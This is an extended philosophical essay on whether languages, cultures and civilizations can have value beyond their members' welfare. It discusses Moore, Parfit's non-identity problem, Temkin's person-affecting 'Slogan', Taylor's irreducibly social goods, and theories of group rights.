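# Whether a Civilization Can Hold Goods That No Individual Experiences

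## What it means to say that all value is good for someone

Value theory is the branch of philosophy that asks what is good and why. Philosophers in this field disagree about wholes that outlast their members, such as languages, cultures, nations, species and humanity. Value individualists hold that only the lives of individuals matter for their own sake, so a language matters because of what it does for the people who speak it, learn it or love its poems. Value holists think that some wholes also matter for their own sake, and that the world could lose something when a language dies out even if nobody's life went worse.

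Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosophy of law, where the dispute has practical consequences. Constitutions and treaties increasingly grant rights to linguistic minorities and Indigenous peoples as groups, and courts that apply these rights need some account of whose good the rights serve.

### Two views about the source of value

Michael Hartney's *Some Confusions Concerning Collective Rights* (1991), written in the context of Canadian arguments over Quebec and aboriginal peoples, defines value individualism as the view that a group has value only through its contribution to the lives of individual human beings. But the idea need not be limited to humans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, most philosophers want one account of welfare for every individual whose life can go well or badly, including non-human animals and perhaps AI systems.

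The legal theorist Miodrag Jovanović defends the opposing view, which he calls "value collectivism", in *Collective Rights: A Legal Theory* (2012). He defines it as the view that collective entities can have "inherent value" independent of what they contribute to their members' well-being, a definition that Newman (2012) quotes and criticises in *Value Collectivism, Collective Rights, and Self-Threatening Theory*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* explains, Jovanović applies the idea only to national, ethnic, linguistic and religious groups, which exist before any law recognises them, and not to business corporations or trade unions. "Value holism" is the wider term, since it also covers wholes such as species and humanity.

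Jovanović's wording needs a small correction. A language can be valuable to people who don't speak it, such as foreign linguists who study its grammar. That value doesn't depend on the speakers' well-being, but an individualist can still accept it because linguists are individuals too. The disagreement is over whether a whole can have value that doesn't depend on any individual's welfare.

Value individualism does not imply that only individuals exist, as Hartney explicitly says in a passage that Corlett (1994) reproduces in *The Problem of Collective Moral Rights*. It could be true even if groups are real and no description of their members captures everything about them. Most things in the universe are not individual human beings, Hartney points out, and that alone does not show that their value has some source other than human lives. McTaggart (1908), in *The Individualism of Value*, believed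 that all of reality forms a single unity, as real and important as its parts, but still argued that the value in it consists of separate values, one for each conscious being.

Whether all value is good for someone is also a separate question from how to explain social events. Max Weber introduced the doctrine now called methodological individualism into the social sciences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* describes it as the claim that social phenomena must be explained through individual actions, and those actions through the mental states that motivate them. Methodological holists answer that some explanations have to mention unions, governments or cultures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* gives the example of unions that protested because the government wanted to lower the minimum wage. A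 sociologist could consider that explanation indispensable and still think that unions matter only for the sake of workers.

*A Natural Rights Case for Libertarianism* also uses the label "value individualism", but for the claim that each person has reason to pursue his or her own well-being. This can cause confusion, because Hartney's view is not egoistic. It is compatible with a life devoted entirely to other people, as long as the point is to benefit them.

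### Final value and value for someone

McTaggart imagines a volcanic eruption, unknown to any conscious being, that makes a district fit for growing vines. Centuries later, people drink the wine. The eruption has instrumental value, meaning that it is good because of what it brings about. The drinkers' enjoyment may have final value, the value something has for its own sake. Many writers call this "intrinsic value", but that phrase has several meanings. Morito, writing on the value of nature, credits John O'Neill with separating three: value that is not instrumental, value that a thing has solely through its non-relational properties, and value that does not depend on anyone's valuing. A language might be worth preserving for its own sake partly because it is old or the last of its family. Those are relations to other things, so the language would have final value but not intrinsic value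 in O'Neill's second sense.

Individualists can value some collective goods as more than tools. Hartney distinguishes his position from what the philosopher Joseph Raz calls "moral individualism", the view that collective goods can have only instrumental value. Money is a means to living well, but talking with a grandmother in the language both of them grew up with may be part of living well. Someone who thinks so values the shared language as more than a tool, yet stays within Hartney's definition, because the language's value still depends on what it contributes to someone's life.

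Being good is also different from being good for someone. The *Well-Being* entry gives the example of the serenity of a Vermeer painting, which is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. Looking at it may be good for us, but that is a separate matter. If the serenity made the world better without benefiting anyone, it would have impersonal value. People also say "good for" of things that have no welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* mentions an outfit that is not good for your tan line, though nobody thinks the interests of tan lines should count in a sum of what is good. Schoolbooks are good for a minority language in at least this loose sense, because they help it survive. Calling them good for the language does not settle the substantive question of whether a language or its community can fare well or badly, as a person can.

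Welfarism is the view that the goodness of an outcome depends only on the welfare of the individuals in it. Raz's "humanistic principle" is similar: whatever makes anything good or bad derives ultimately from its actual or possible contribution to human life and its quality. The *Well-Being* entry extends this principle to non-human lives to arrive at welfarism. People who accept value individualism usually accept welfarism too, but McTaggart's view shows that the first doesn't require the second. He holds that nothing is ultimately good except conscious beings and their conscious states, and he counts virtue among the candidates. An act of generosity could then be good even if it left the generous person worse off. McTaggart therefore places all value in individual lives without saying that all of it is good for the individuals who live them. Hartney ties the value of groups to well-being,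 and his version of value individualism is the one people mean when they say that all value is good for someone.

People are drawn to the view that all value is good for someone because they think ethics is for the sake of individuals. In Chappell's *Person centered objections to value* (2009), an objector complains that holists worry about the world as a whole when only particular individuals are ultimately worth caring about. Chappell also recognizes that appealing to individual standpoints will not settle much by itself, because anyone who already finds holism plausible can ask why those should be the only standpoints that count.

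### What makes a life go well

If all value lies in welfare, what counts as valuable depends on what welfare is. Most philosophers start from Derek Parfit's classification in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes and then criticises.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain in it. Jeremy Bentham held that the value of a pleasure depends on its duration and intensity. The *Well-Being* entry sets out a well-known difficulty with this view. If only quantity counts, a barely sentient oyster with a faint, steady pleasure would have a better life than a fulfilled human who lived to eighty, provided the oyster lived long enough. Some hedonists accept this conclusion. John Stuart Mill tried to avoid it by adding quality to Bentham's two measures, though critics doubt that "higher" pleasures are higher because they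 are more pleasant.

Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Economists made this view popular because choices are easier to observe than feelings. On this view, a desire is fulfilled when the thing desired happens, whether or not the person feels satisfied or ever hears of it. The simple version has trouble with bad desires. Parfit describes a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, with an endless free supply to meet it. It is hard to believe that starting to take this drug would improve anyone's life. Refined versions count only desires about one's life as a whole, or only those a person would keep if fully informed. Even these versions have trouble with John Rawls's example of a brilliant and well-informed mathematician who wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns.

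Objective list theorists hold that things such as knowledge and friendship are good for people whether or not they bring pleasure or satisfy a desire. Opponents find this view elitist. One reply is a hybrid theory, on which such goods benefit only people who enjoy or want them.

How much of an old language's value individualists can explain depends on which of these theories they hold. A hedonist can value the language for the pleasure of speaking it and for little else. A desire theorist can also count the speakers' wish that it should outlive them. A list theorist could include membership of a living culture on the list of things that are good for a person. The more of the language's value a theory can explain in terms of what is good for individuals, the less is left that only holism can explain, so an argument for holism that works against hedonists may not work against other individualists.

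### Goods that nobody feels

Robert Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974) presents the standard case against the view that only feelings matter. Nozick imagines a machine that stimulates your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank. Every two years you come out briefly to choose your next experiences from a large library, but while inside you believe that everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay out. Nozick expects most of us to refuse to plug in for life. He suggests that we want to do things as well as experience doing them, and that we want to be a certain sort of person, which someone in a tank is not.

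In 1989 he added a case that doesn't involve a machine. A man takes pride in his art, his marriage and his children, but the critics only pretend to admire his work, his wife has secret affairs and his children detest him. He never finds out. Few people would want that life for their own children, however pleasant it felt.

The man experiences nothing bad, yet it is natural to say that things are going badly for him. Claiming that no one experiences something is therefore different from claiming that it benefits or harms no one. An individualist who accepts Nozick's verdict can say that real friendship is good for a person in a way that perfectly faked friendship is not. Nozick himself thinks contact with reality matters whether or not we desire it, so he is closer here to the list theorists than to the desire theorists. Hedonists resist the verdict. They can reply that we prize real achievement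 because people who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it, so even by hedonist standards we are better off having the intuition. That reply has some force, and the *Well-Being* entry warns against dismissing hedonism on the strength of this one example. Still, Nozick and the hedonist disagree about what is good for the man in the story, and neither position requires value that is good for no one.

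If a person's welfare can depend on facts that the person never experiences, then some of a civilization's goods may be good for people even though no one experiences them. The harder question is whether a civilization can also hold goods that benefit no one.

### Three claims that holists make

People who call themselves holists, or who sound like holists, may be defending any of three positions.

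The mildest objection to the view that all value is good for someone is that some goods exist only between people. Nobody can have a conversation, a friendship or a living language alone, and the philosopher Charles Taylor calls goods of this kind irreducibly social. Individualists can accept this, as McTaggart did in 1908 with the example of love. If A and B love each other, there is one relation, but on his analysis there are two goods, A's state of loving and B's state of being loved, and the relation itself is not a third good. He may have divided the good in the wrong place, but a good that takes two people to produce may still be good only for those two.

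A bolder claim is that a group, such as a people or a church, can itself fare well or badly, and that its welfare is more than a summary of how its members are doing. Wiland, who maps the possible relations between group and individual welfare, finds "shockingly little" philosophical work on the question. Everyday talk is poor evidence for the claim. McTaggart remarks that one town can be more drunken than another although no town can get drunk, and "the community is thriving" may likewise be shorthand for facts about its members. Newman offers another deflationary reading, using the example of a minority that runs its own schools. The schools may create extra work for most members and directly satisfy few of their interests, but they keep the community going, and the community is part of its members' lives. Newman calls the minority's interest in the schools irreducibly collective but denies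 that it requires the group to have inherent value.

The most radical claim is that some wholes, such as cultures or species, have impersonal value, meaning that they make the world better without being good for any person or group. A holist who takes this view doesn't have to explain what it is for a group to fare well, but must accept that something can be good without benefiting anyone or anything.

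*Collective rights and the value of groups* (Haksar, 1998) takes an intermediate position, distinguishing ends in themselves from things that are merely intrinsically good. An end in itself must not be replaced by a potential alternative, even one that would do more good. Haksar argues that only beings with a consciousness of their own are plausible candidates for that status, so groups have it at most derivatively. Yet he allows that what a collective does can sometimes be intrinsically good, and that this bears on which groups to keep and which to change.

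### Two worlds and one language

Real cases rarely separate these claims, because people's welfare and the fate of their group change together. Hartney discusses Michael McDonald's example of a linguistic minority whose children would do better individually by assimilating, though their assimilation might end the community. Hartney wonders whether McDonald means that the community has an interest of its own, or only that some members' interests conflict with those of the members taken together, and the example does not settle the question.

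An equal-welfare comparison removes the second possibility by comparing two outcomes that have the same people at the same welfare and differ only in some collective feature. In one world, for example, a few hundred people still speak an old language at home. In the other, those same people gave it up when they were young, and nobody speaks it. Hartney observes that a group can end because its members cease to exist or because they cease to belong to it, with different moral implications, and here the speakers have only stopped belonging. A woman who sings the old lullabies in the first world sings others in the second, where a friendship she has only there makes up exactly for whatever she lost. Everyone else who ever lives is also equally well off in both worlds. Is the world with the language better?

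A welfarist has to answer no. Each person is equally well off in both worlds, so the worlds are equally good by Pareto indifference, the principle that outcomes equally good for everyone are equally good. Concern for equality gives no reason to prefer either world. A holist who believes in impersonal value can answer yes. So can someone who believes in group welfare, because they can say that the linguistic community fares worse in the second world even though no person does. The claim that some goods exist only between people does not settle the question by itself, because whatever the speakers gain from sharing a language is already part of their welfare.

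It is hard to imagine this comparison while holding everyone's overall welfare fixed. On a desire theory, anyone in the second world who wishes the language had survived is worse off for that reason, so the example must include compensation for them too. A list theorist who counts cultural membership as a good must replace it with something of equal worth. Someone who feels that the second world is poorer may be responding to the loss of the language itself, or may not really believe that the lullaby singer lost nothing overall.

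## Whether something can be good without being good for anyone

Anyone who thinks that the world without the old language is no worse can back up that verdict with a short argument:

1. Whatever is good is good for someone or something.
2. Only individuals can benefit from anything. Languages, cultures and species can't.
3. So whatever is good is good for some individual.

The argument is valid, so holists have to reject one of its premises. Believers in impersonal value reject the first, and believers in group welfare reject the second.

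The first premise has two readings. On the simple reading, anything good is good for someone. On the comparative reading, known as the person-affecting claim, one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. The difference matters when a person exists in one outcome but not in the other. A happy life is clearly good for the woman who lives it, but it is much harder to say whether it is better for her than never having existed, since then she would not be there to be worse off.

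### Moore's two worlds

The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick expected nearly everyone to agree, on reflection, with something close to the first premise. G. E. Moore quotes him at length, before attacking him, in the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica* (1903). Sidgwick claims that, apart from the qualities of human beings, things are good only in relation to human existence, or at least to "some consciousness or feeling". In his view, nobody would think it rational to produce natural beauty that no human being could ever contemplate, even though we call landscapes good because they are beautiful. He admits that people pursue beauty and knowledge without thinking about who benefits. A scholar, for example, may care more about the growth of knowledge than about who has it. Still, he thinks that once we see the alternatives clearly, we will agree that beauty and knowledge are worth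 seeking only so far as they contribute to happiness or to the perfection of human existence.

Moore replies that he does consider it rational to aim at beauty that nobody will see. He asks us to picture one world as beautiful as we can imagine, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in exquisite proportion, and another that is a heap of filth. No human being has ever lived in either world or ever could. Moore thinks it is still better that the beautiful world exist, and that we would even have a duty to produce it if we could do nothing better. He grants that in any real choice the effects on conscious beings would matter more. But he needs only this one case, because if beauty makes an unseen world better, it also adds value to a world full of admirers, beyond the enjoyment they get from it.

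Moore excludes only human beings, but Sidgwick's principle also mentions other minds, so a fair test must also remove the birds and any watching gods. Then no one is left who could benefit, and if the beautiful world is still better, the first premise is false on both readings. The last-man case, which environmental philosophers use to ask whether nature matters apart from us, works in much the same way.

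Even someone who shares Moore's intuition may hesitate to give the thought experiment much weight. You have to imagine the filthy world from some point of view, and imagining it that way evokes disgust. So you can't easily tell whether you are judging the world or the experience of looking at it.

Moore's own definition of beauty makes this problem worse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), he defined the beautiful as something it is good in itself to contemplate with admiration. If so, calling an unseen world beautiful means that it would be good to contemplate, and it isn't obvious why that would make the world better if nobody can see it.

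Later in *Principia Ethica*, Moore said that beauty on its own has little value at most and may have none. By the time of his *Ethics* (1912) he held, as Sidgwick had, that everything good in itself involves some state of consciousness. His change of mind doesn't refute the earlier argument, but the intuition behind it is a weak foundation for impersonal value if its best-known defender didn't insist on it.

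Even the later Moore did not accept the first premise as individualists mean it. He and his contemporaries had no separate concept of well-being, and when they called something good for a woman, they often meant only that it was good and was in her life. An individualist thinks her friendships make the world better because they are good for her, whereas on Moore's analysis they are simply good, and count as good for her because they are hers. Like McTaggart, he could hold that all value involves minds and still deny that all of it consists in benefits.

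### Wholes that are worth more than their parts

Sidgwick also argued that because a world without pleasure would contain nothing of value, pleasure is the only ultimate good. Moore answered that pleasure might be necessary for value without being the only thing that contributes to it. Once pleasure is present, love or the awareness of beauty could raise the value of the whole, even if neither would be worth anything alone.

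This reply relies on Moore's principle of organic unities, that a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of the values its parts have separately. Suppose one thing has value *a* by itself and another has value *b*. When they stand in the right relation, the whole they form may have an additional value *c*, which belongs to it "as a whole". Its total value is then *a* + *b* + *c*, where *c* can be positive, negative or zero.

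With invented numbers, admiring an imaginary waterfall might be worth 10, and a real waterfall that nobody sees might be worth 0. Moore thinks admiring a waterfall is significantly better when the waterfall exists and causes the admiration. If that is worth 25, then *c* is 15, and the 15 belongs to neither the waterfall nor the feeling.

He explains deserved punishment in the same way. Suppose a man's wickedness has a value of −10, his suffering has a value of −5, and their combination has a value of 8 as a whole. The total is then −7, which is better than the −10 of unpunished wickedness. The pain is still bad, which explains why a decent person may feel sorrow at a just punishment.

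A holist can apply the formula to a language. Adding up the value of each speaker's life might miss some value that the lives have only in combination. This answers the objection that a community can't be worth more than the lives in it because it contains nothing else. But the principle doesn't assign a value to *c* in any particular case, and *c* could be zero for every linguistic community. A holist still has to persuade us that the world with the language is better, because we would need to believe that before giving *c* a positive value.

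Individualists can use organic unities too. Moore insisted that a part keeps exactly the same value wherever it occurs, because he thought a thing's intrinsic value could not depend on its relations to anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an alternative on which the part itself becomes more valuable when combined with certain other things, so that its value rises from *a* to *a* + *c*, while the total value of the whole is the same as on Moore's view. On this alternative, a conversation between two old friends might be worth more because they hold it in a living language, and if that makes the friends' lives go better, an individualist can count the extra value.

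### Different people at 40 and at 80

Philosophers more often attack the comparative reading of the first premise. Larry Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, calls it "the Slogan" because people tend to invoke it by asking, rhetorically, how an outcome could be worse if there is nobody for whom it is worse. He thinks it underlies Nozick's argument that a basketball star may keep the money his fans freely pay to watch him, since third parties still have what they had before. He thinks it also underlies the levelling-down objection, which says that equality has no value in itself because pulling the better-off down to everyone else's level helps nobody. Temkin argues that the Slogan can support these arguments only if it means that an outcome can't be worse in *any* respect unless it is worse for someone in some respect.

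His first objection is the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous. In Parfit (2017), *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, a woman called Clare can conceive a child now, who will have a disease and die at forty, or wait two months and conceive a child who will live to eighty. Most of us think it would be worse if she didn't wait. But it wouldn't be worse for the child she conceives now, whose life is well worth living, because if she waited she would have a different child and this one would never exist.

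The same thing happens on a larger scale when a community chooses between a cheap energy policy and an expensive one. Suppose everyone alive today does equally well under both, but in a later century people have a welfare of 40 each under the cheap policy and 80 each under the expensive one. The two later populations are equally large, and any life above zero is worth living. The policy affects who meets whom and when they conceive children, so after enough time the two populations have no members in common.

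Nobody is worse off under the cheap policy. People alive today are not, the people at 40 would not have existed under the expensive policy, and the people at 80 never exist under the cheap one. The person-affecting claim therefore implies that the future at 40 is no worse than the future at 80, which is very hard to believe.

We can't explain what the community did wrong by saying that it violated the rights of the people at 40. Parfit uses another imaginary mother, Sarah, to show why this sort of explanation fails. Any child Sarah has will live well but die at forty, and most of us don't think she acts wrongly in having one. Clare treats her child just as Sarah treats hers. If only Clare does something wrong, the reason must be that she could have had a different child with a longer life.

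Some philosophers accept the implication, and others think that a loss matters less when it is worse for nobody. The implication is harder to accept in a case from Arrhenius (2015), *The Affirmative Answer to the Existential Question and the Person Affecting Restriction*. We can bring about a future in which everyone has an excellent life, or one in which the same number of different people have hellish lives, and neither choice is better or worse for us. If existence can't be better or worse for a person than non-existence, the person-affecting claim implies that the first future is not better. Arrhenius concludes that anyone who takes that view of existence has to give up the claim.

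### Benefits to people who might never have existed

But existence may be better or worse for someone than non-existence, as Nils Holtug argues in *On the value of coming into existence* (2001). John Broome objects that if living were better for a woman than never having lived, then never having lived would have been worse for her, and there would have been nobody for whom it could be worse. Arrhenius, who has also defended the view, thinks a reasonable version can avoid this problem. If she exists, her life can be better for her than never existing, but it doesn't follow that she would have been worse off if she had never existed.

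Holtug also proposes a wider version of the person-affecting claim. In Arrhenius's formulation, if outcome A is better than outcome B, then A would be better than B for someone who would exist if either A or B came about. In the energy policy case, this allows the future at 80 to be better, because if the people at 80 come to exist, the expensive policy is better for them than the alternative in which they never live. Holtug's *Good for Whom?* discusses the non-identity objection as part of a reply to Temkin.

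The wider claim sets a condition that any ranking must meet, but it doesn't imply that the future at 80 is better. The people at 40 would also benefit from existing, so the claim equally allows the opposite ranking. A theory that satisfies it still has to explain why the larger benefits outweigh the smaller ones. The condition does rule out some theories. Arrhenius points out that it conflicts with average utilitarianism, which can count a future as worse because it contains extra people whose lives are good but below the average, even though their existence would make the outcome worse for nobody.

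Parfit reached a similar position without claiming that existence is better for anyone than non-existence. He held that a person who comes into existence with a good life receives an "existential benefit", which is good for that person even though never existing would not have been worse for them. On his Wide Principle, one of two outcomes is in one way worse if it benefits people less than the other would have benefited people, even if the two outcomes contain different people. The future at 40 is worse because it is less good for its inhabitants than the future at 80 would have been for theirs. Parfit had once proposed solving the problem with principles that don't mention benefits to particular people. In 2017, in an essay he left unfinished when he died, he called that proposal a bad mistake.

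In *The benefits of coming into existence*, Bykvist (2007) supports the distinction Parfit needs. He argues that nothing has value for you if you don't exist, not even neutral value, so creating you can't make you better off than you would have been. Creating you can still give you things that are good for you. If that is right, the non-identity problem refutes the comparative reading of the first premise but not the simple one. Everything that makes the future at 80 good may still be good for someone in it.

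Philosophers who solve the nonidentity problem impersonally usually still judge outcomes by welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* identifies the standard impersonal solution as total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being regardless of who exists. *Person-affecting moralities* (Holtug 2004) describes impersonal moralities as holding that "welfare is good, period". In this debate, "impersonal" means that it doesn't matter whose welfare it is, whereas holists use the word for value that isn't anyone's welfare.

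Suppose we change the energy example so that both policies lead to populations at 80, but a hundred old languages survive only under the expensive one. Total utilitarians rank the two futures equally, and Parfit's Wide Principle gives no reason to prefer either. Even if the original case refutes the person-affecting claim, it doesn't follow that the languages count for anything in this one. The non-identity problem shows that we may have to compare the welfare of different people. It gives no direct support to holists about cultures or civilizations, because the futures that cause the problem differ in how well people's lives go.

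### Sinners who do better than saints

Temkin has another objection that does reach beyond welfare. He worries that people will treat non-identity cases as a peculiar exception, so he describes two afterlives with the same people in both. In the first, saints and sinners each fare as well as they deserve. In the second, the saints fare just as well as in the first, but the sinners fare even better than the saints. The second afterlife is worse for nobody, so the Slogan implies that it is worse in no respect. Temkin thinks it is less just, and that this is bad even if it harms no one.

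Holtug's wider claim doesn't help here, because nobody's existence is in question. If Temkin is right, the value of an outcome depends on what people deserve as well as on how they fare, so welfarism is false.

Broome replies that suffering an injustice is bad for you, so the saints are worse off when the sinners overtake them. Temkin doubts this because the saints may know nothing about the sinners, or may even be glad for them. Their ignorance alone doesn't show that they are unharmed, since the man whose family secretly despises him is also ignorant and still seems badly off. But he lacks real love and friendship, while it is hard to name anything the saints lack.

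Temkin then grants Broome's point and changes the case. The saints now gain so much in the second afterlife that they are better off there even after we subtract the harm of the injustice, though still worse off than the sinners. Everyone is better off, but the injustice still seems bad to Temkin. In a further variation there are only sinners, who fare far better than they deserve, so there is nobody the injustice could harm. Broome answers that desert concerns only how people fare relative to one another, so a world of flourishing sinners contains no injustice. Temkin objects that Broome would then have to consider a world where everyone has a wretched life just as fair as one where decent citizens do well and vicious thugs do badly.

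Broome finds it more obvious that outcomes are equally good if they are equally good for each person, while Temkin finds it more obvious that mass murderers should not fare better than saints. Someone who doesn't believe that wicked people deserve to fare badly will see little reason in the example to reject Broome's principle.

Even if Temkin's argument succeeds, it doesn't show that cultures have impersonal value. The justice he has in mind concerns how well individuals fare compared with what they deserve, and he says that individuals, rather than societies, are the proper objects of moral concern. He also kept some sympathy for person-affecting ideas, and later defended a person-affecting view in *Rethinking the Good*. The simplest version of that view says that one outcome can be better than another only if someone fares better in it. Ross (2015) criticises the view in *Rethinking the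 person-affecting principle*.

Individualists can keep the Slogan by adopting a broad list of things that are good for people and including justice on it, so that injustice is always bad for someone. Temkin replies that this saves the Slogan "only by robbing it of its teeth", because defenders of any other ideal can do the same. An egalitarian can add equality to the list, and someone who loves an old language can add its survival. The Slogan then gives no grounds for excluding either one.

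If the language is on the list, its death is bad for the lullaby singer in one respect, even though her friendship makes up for it. The Slogan, as Temkin reads it, then allows that the world without the language is also worse in one respect. To conclude that the two worlds are equally good overall, an individualist also needs Pareto indifference.

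## Goods that people can only have together

Individualists can explain more of a language's value if they list it among the things that are good for a person, but it is an odd item to include. A castaway can keep her health and her knowledge of botany, but she can't keep a language alive or have a friendship by herself. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argues in "Irreducibly Social Goods" (1990, reprinted in 1995) that goods like these don't divide into separate goods for separate people, and he thinks welfarists are wrong to assume they do. If he is right, individualists may not be entitled to list such goods.

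### Thoughts that need a language

Utilitarians usually deny that any goods are irreducibly social. Helfer and Camati (2019), in *Bens irredutivelmente sociais como pressuposto para a defesa de direitos coletivos*, set out three assumptions that Taylor finds behind this denial. The first is consequentialism, the view that an action's value depends on its results. The second is that we should judge those results by the happiness or satisfaction they bring. The third, which Taylor calls atomism, is that satisfaction always belongs to particular individuals.

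Atomism, the belief that every good is some individual's good, matters most here. A person can hold it and still reject consequentialism, for example because she thinks promises bind us whatever the results. Helfer and Camati find it strange that Taylor blames only utilitarians, since the social contract tradition also starts from separate individuals. They add that John Rawls accused utilitarians of not taking the distinction between persons seriously, so it is debatable whether utilitarians are individualists.

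Taylor accepts that individuals do all the thinking, but he denies that we can make sense of their thoughts one person at a time. Atomism looks like common sense at first because, although a society has offices, laws and ranks, people hold the offices and obey the laws, and only people think or act. Believing in anything more seems to mean believing in a ghostly collective mind.

A Neolithic village could not have built a pyramid, because it didn't have enough slaves. Nobody in the village could have thought of a neighbour as sophisticated either, but that was because the villagers had no vocabulary in which the word could mean anything. Taylor calls things "plain events" if we can understand them without such a background, and "meaning events" if we can't. He thinks Hobbes, Locke and Condillac misunderstood language because they treated every event as plain.

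Taylor borrows two terms from the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure to describe the background. *Langue* is the code that speakers of a language share, and *parole* is what they say on particular occasions. A man who says "good morning" relies on a code that he did not invent and can't change alone. But the code exists only because people go on talking, and their talk alters it over time. Taylor thinks social roles work the same way. When a judge sends someone to prison, she is the one who acts, but her words would only be a threat without a shared practice of trials and verdicts.

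This is a good argument against trying to describe each person's thoughts separately and then build a society out of them. It doesn't yet show what is valuable, and Taylor warns against a similar inference in politics. Sadian (2009) explains in *Arguing from Identity* that Taylor separates "ontological" questions, about what social life consists of, from "advocacy" questions, about how far policy should favour individual rights or collective goals. "Taking an ontological position doesn't amount to advocating something," Taylor writes, though it can show which options make sense. He calls people on his side of the ontological question holists. A value individualist can be a holist in that sense, since Hartney's view doesn't require that only individuals exist.

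### A dam and a friendship

Taylor therefore needs a separate argument about value, and he illustrates it with a dam. A dam that holds back a flood saves house A, house B and so on, and all of its value lies in the houses it saves. He calls such goods convergent. Robert Moore (2013) explains in *Charles Taylor's Langue/Parole and Alasdair MacIntyre's "Networks of Giving and Receiving"* that national defence is similar. In practice people have to share an army, but a household that raised its own could in theory protect only itself. Friendship is different because nobody could have one alone, even in theory and with unlimited money.

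Taylor thinks a culture that makes certain acts, feelings or ways of life conceivable can't be divided up the way a dam's benefits can. People everywhere run into burning buildings, but whether doing so makes someone a hero depends on a community's standards. Frankness and equality also need a culture that recognises them as virtues. Where everyone believes in strict ranks, a servant who talks to a duke as an equal just seems rude. In a passage that Rothfork quotes in his notes on *Charles Taylor, Philosophical Arguments*, Taylor concludes that if such virtues are worth cultivating, then the cultures behind them are worth fostering "not as contingent instruments, but for themselves". A dam is a contingent instrument because a drainage channel could keep the town just as dry, whereas a different culture would not sustain the same kind of heroism.

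Taylor also includes goods that consist partly in a common understanding. Something is common in his sense when we acknowledge that it exists for us, rather than only for me and for you. Two colleagues might secretly admire each other for years without being friends, because friends know that they are friends and both understand that the friendship is worth looking after. Hoipkemier (2018) adds ballroom dancing and ensemble music as examples. Taylor says much the same about citizenship, because he thinks that taking part in one's own government, rather than merely obeying it, is an essential part of human dignity.

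These two kinds of good often occur together. A culture can hold equality as a value only while its members share an understanding that equality matters.

Helfer and Camati point out that this argument shows that a practice depends on a shared background, but not that the practice is good. A blood feud also needs a community that understands insult, honour and revenge. Taylor thinks we can compare values by reasoning about whether moving from one outlook to another would reduce error, but Helfer and Camati doubt that this is enough to tell us which collective demands deserve support. Taylor's conclusion about cultures is also conditional. He holds that they are worth fostering if the virtues and experiences they make possible are worth having. To know whether a culture has value beyond its members, we would still have to know whether those virtues and experiences matter only because they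 make people's lives go better.

### Who has a right to an orchestra?

Legal philosophers became interested in the same goods because they wanted to know whether some rights can belong only to groups. Economists call a good public if nobody in the group can be shut out of it and one person's use leaves no less for the others. Clean air fits that description, but each person breathes it individually. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights*, the legal theorist Denise Réaume concludes that a factory owner who pollutes the air may violate each resident's own right to breathe.

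Réaume contrasts clean air with what she calls participatory goods, which a person can enjoy only if others enjoy them too. Her examples include friendship and team games. People produce and enjoy these goods at the same time, and producing them together is part of what they value. *Group rights and shared interests* quotes her as saying that the "good is the participation". A violinist may have an individual right not to be kept out of an orchestra, but Réaume thinks only a group can hold a right that the orchestra play as an orchestra, if such a right exists.

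Jeremy Waldron calls similar goods "communal" and makes a stronger claim about who enjoys them. He thinks the enjoyment at a convivial party is "primarily a property of the group" rather than of each guest separately, though he denies that this gives the party a mind of its own. *Group rights and shared interests* objects that enjoyment needs someone to do the enjoying. If that is the group, we have to treat the group as a separate subject after all. If it is the guests, each enjoys the party in the others' company, and each one's mood depends on everyone else's. The second description fits most parties well enough, since a guest who goes home early takes her own enjoyment with her, even if the others then enjoy the party a little less.

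James Morauta argues against Réaume that an individual could in principle have a right to a participatory good. For example, one man could have the right to make his neighbours speak his language with him whenever he likes, and they would have a duty to comply. This would be a nasty arrangement, but nothing about languages makes it impossible. The objection doesn't work for friendship, since people can't be friends under orders, but it does work for any participatory good that doesn't need willing participants. We reject the arrangement because it gives one man a power over his neighbours that they don't have over him. Réaume's conclusion about who may claim a participatory good therefore depends partly on a moral belief in people's equal standing, and not only on the fact that the good takes several people.

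Réaume doesn't want anyone to have that power either. She thinks a linguistic minority may have rights against outsiders, such as a right that the majority maintain arrangements that let the minority keep using its language, but she doesn't think the minority may force reluctant members to speak it. Taylor allows a society to pursue collective goals as long as it protects fundamental liberties. Helfer and Camati give the example of Quebec, where the children of French speakers may attend only French-language public schools. Such a rule binds members of the group as well as outsiders.

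*Group rights and shared interests* argues that a minority that makes its claim only against outsiders is no longer claiming the participatory good itself. A right to that good would place a duty on people who could speak the language but don't, and those people belong to the minority. The minority would then hold a right against itself, which makes no sense unless the group is something separate from its members. Outsiders can pay for schools and television programmes, but these only make participation possible, and we can think of them as resources in which each speaker has a share.

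Joseph Raz describes collective rights without relying on participatory goods at all. He sets three conditions:

1. The interests of human beings justify placing someone under a duty.
2. People have those interests because they belong to a group, and what they have a right to is a public good that benefits them in that role.
3. No single member's interest in the good is enough to justify the duty.

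Suppose heavy traffic makes it dangerous to walk around a city. One pedestrian's interest in safe walkways can't justify the expense of building them, but the interests of all the pedestrians together might. The pedestrians would then have a right together that none of them has alone. A right can therefore be collective even when the good isn't, since each pedestrian uses the walkways separately. Raz's conditions include only the interests of human beings, as his humanistic principle would lead us to expect.

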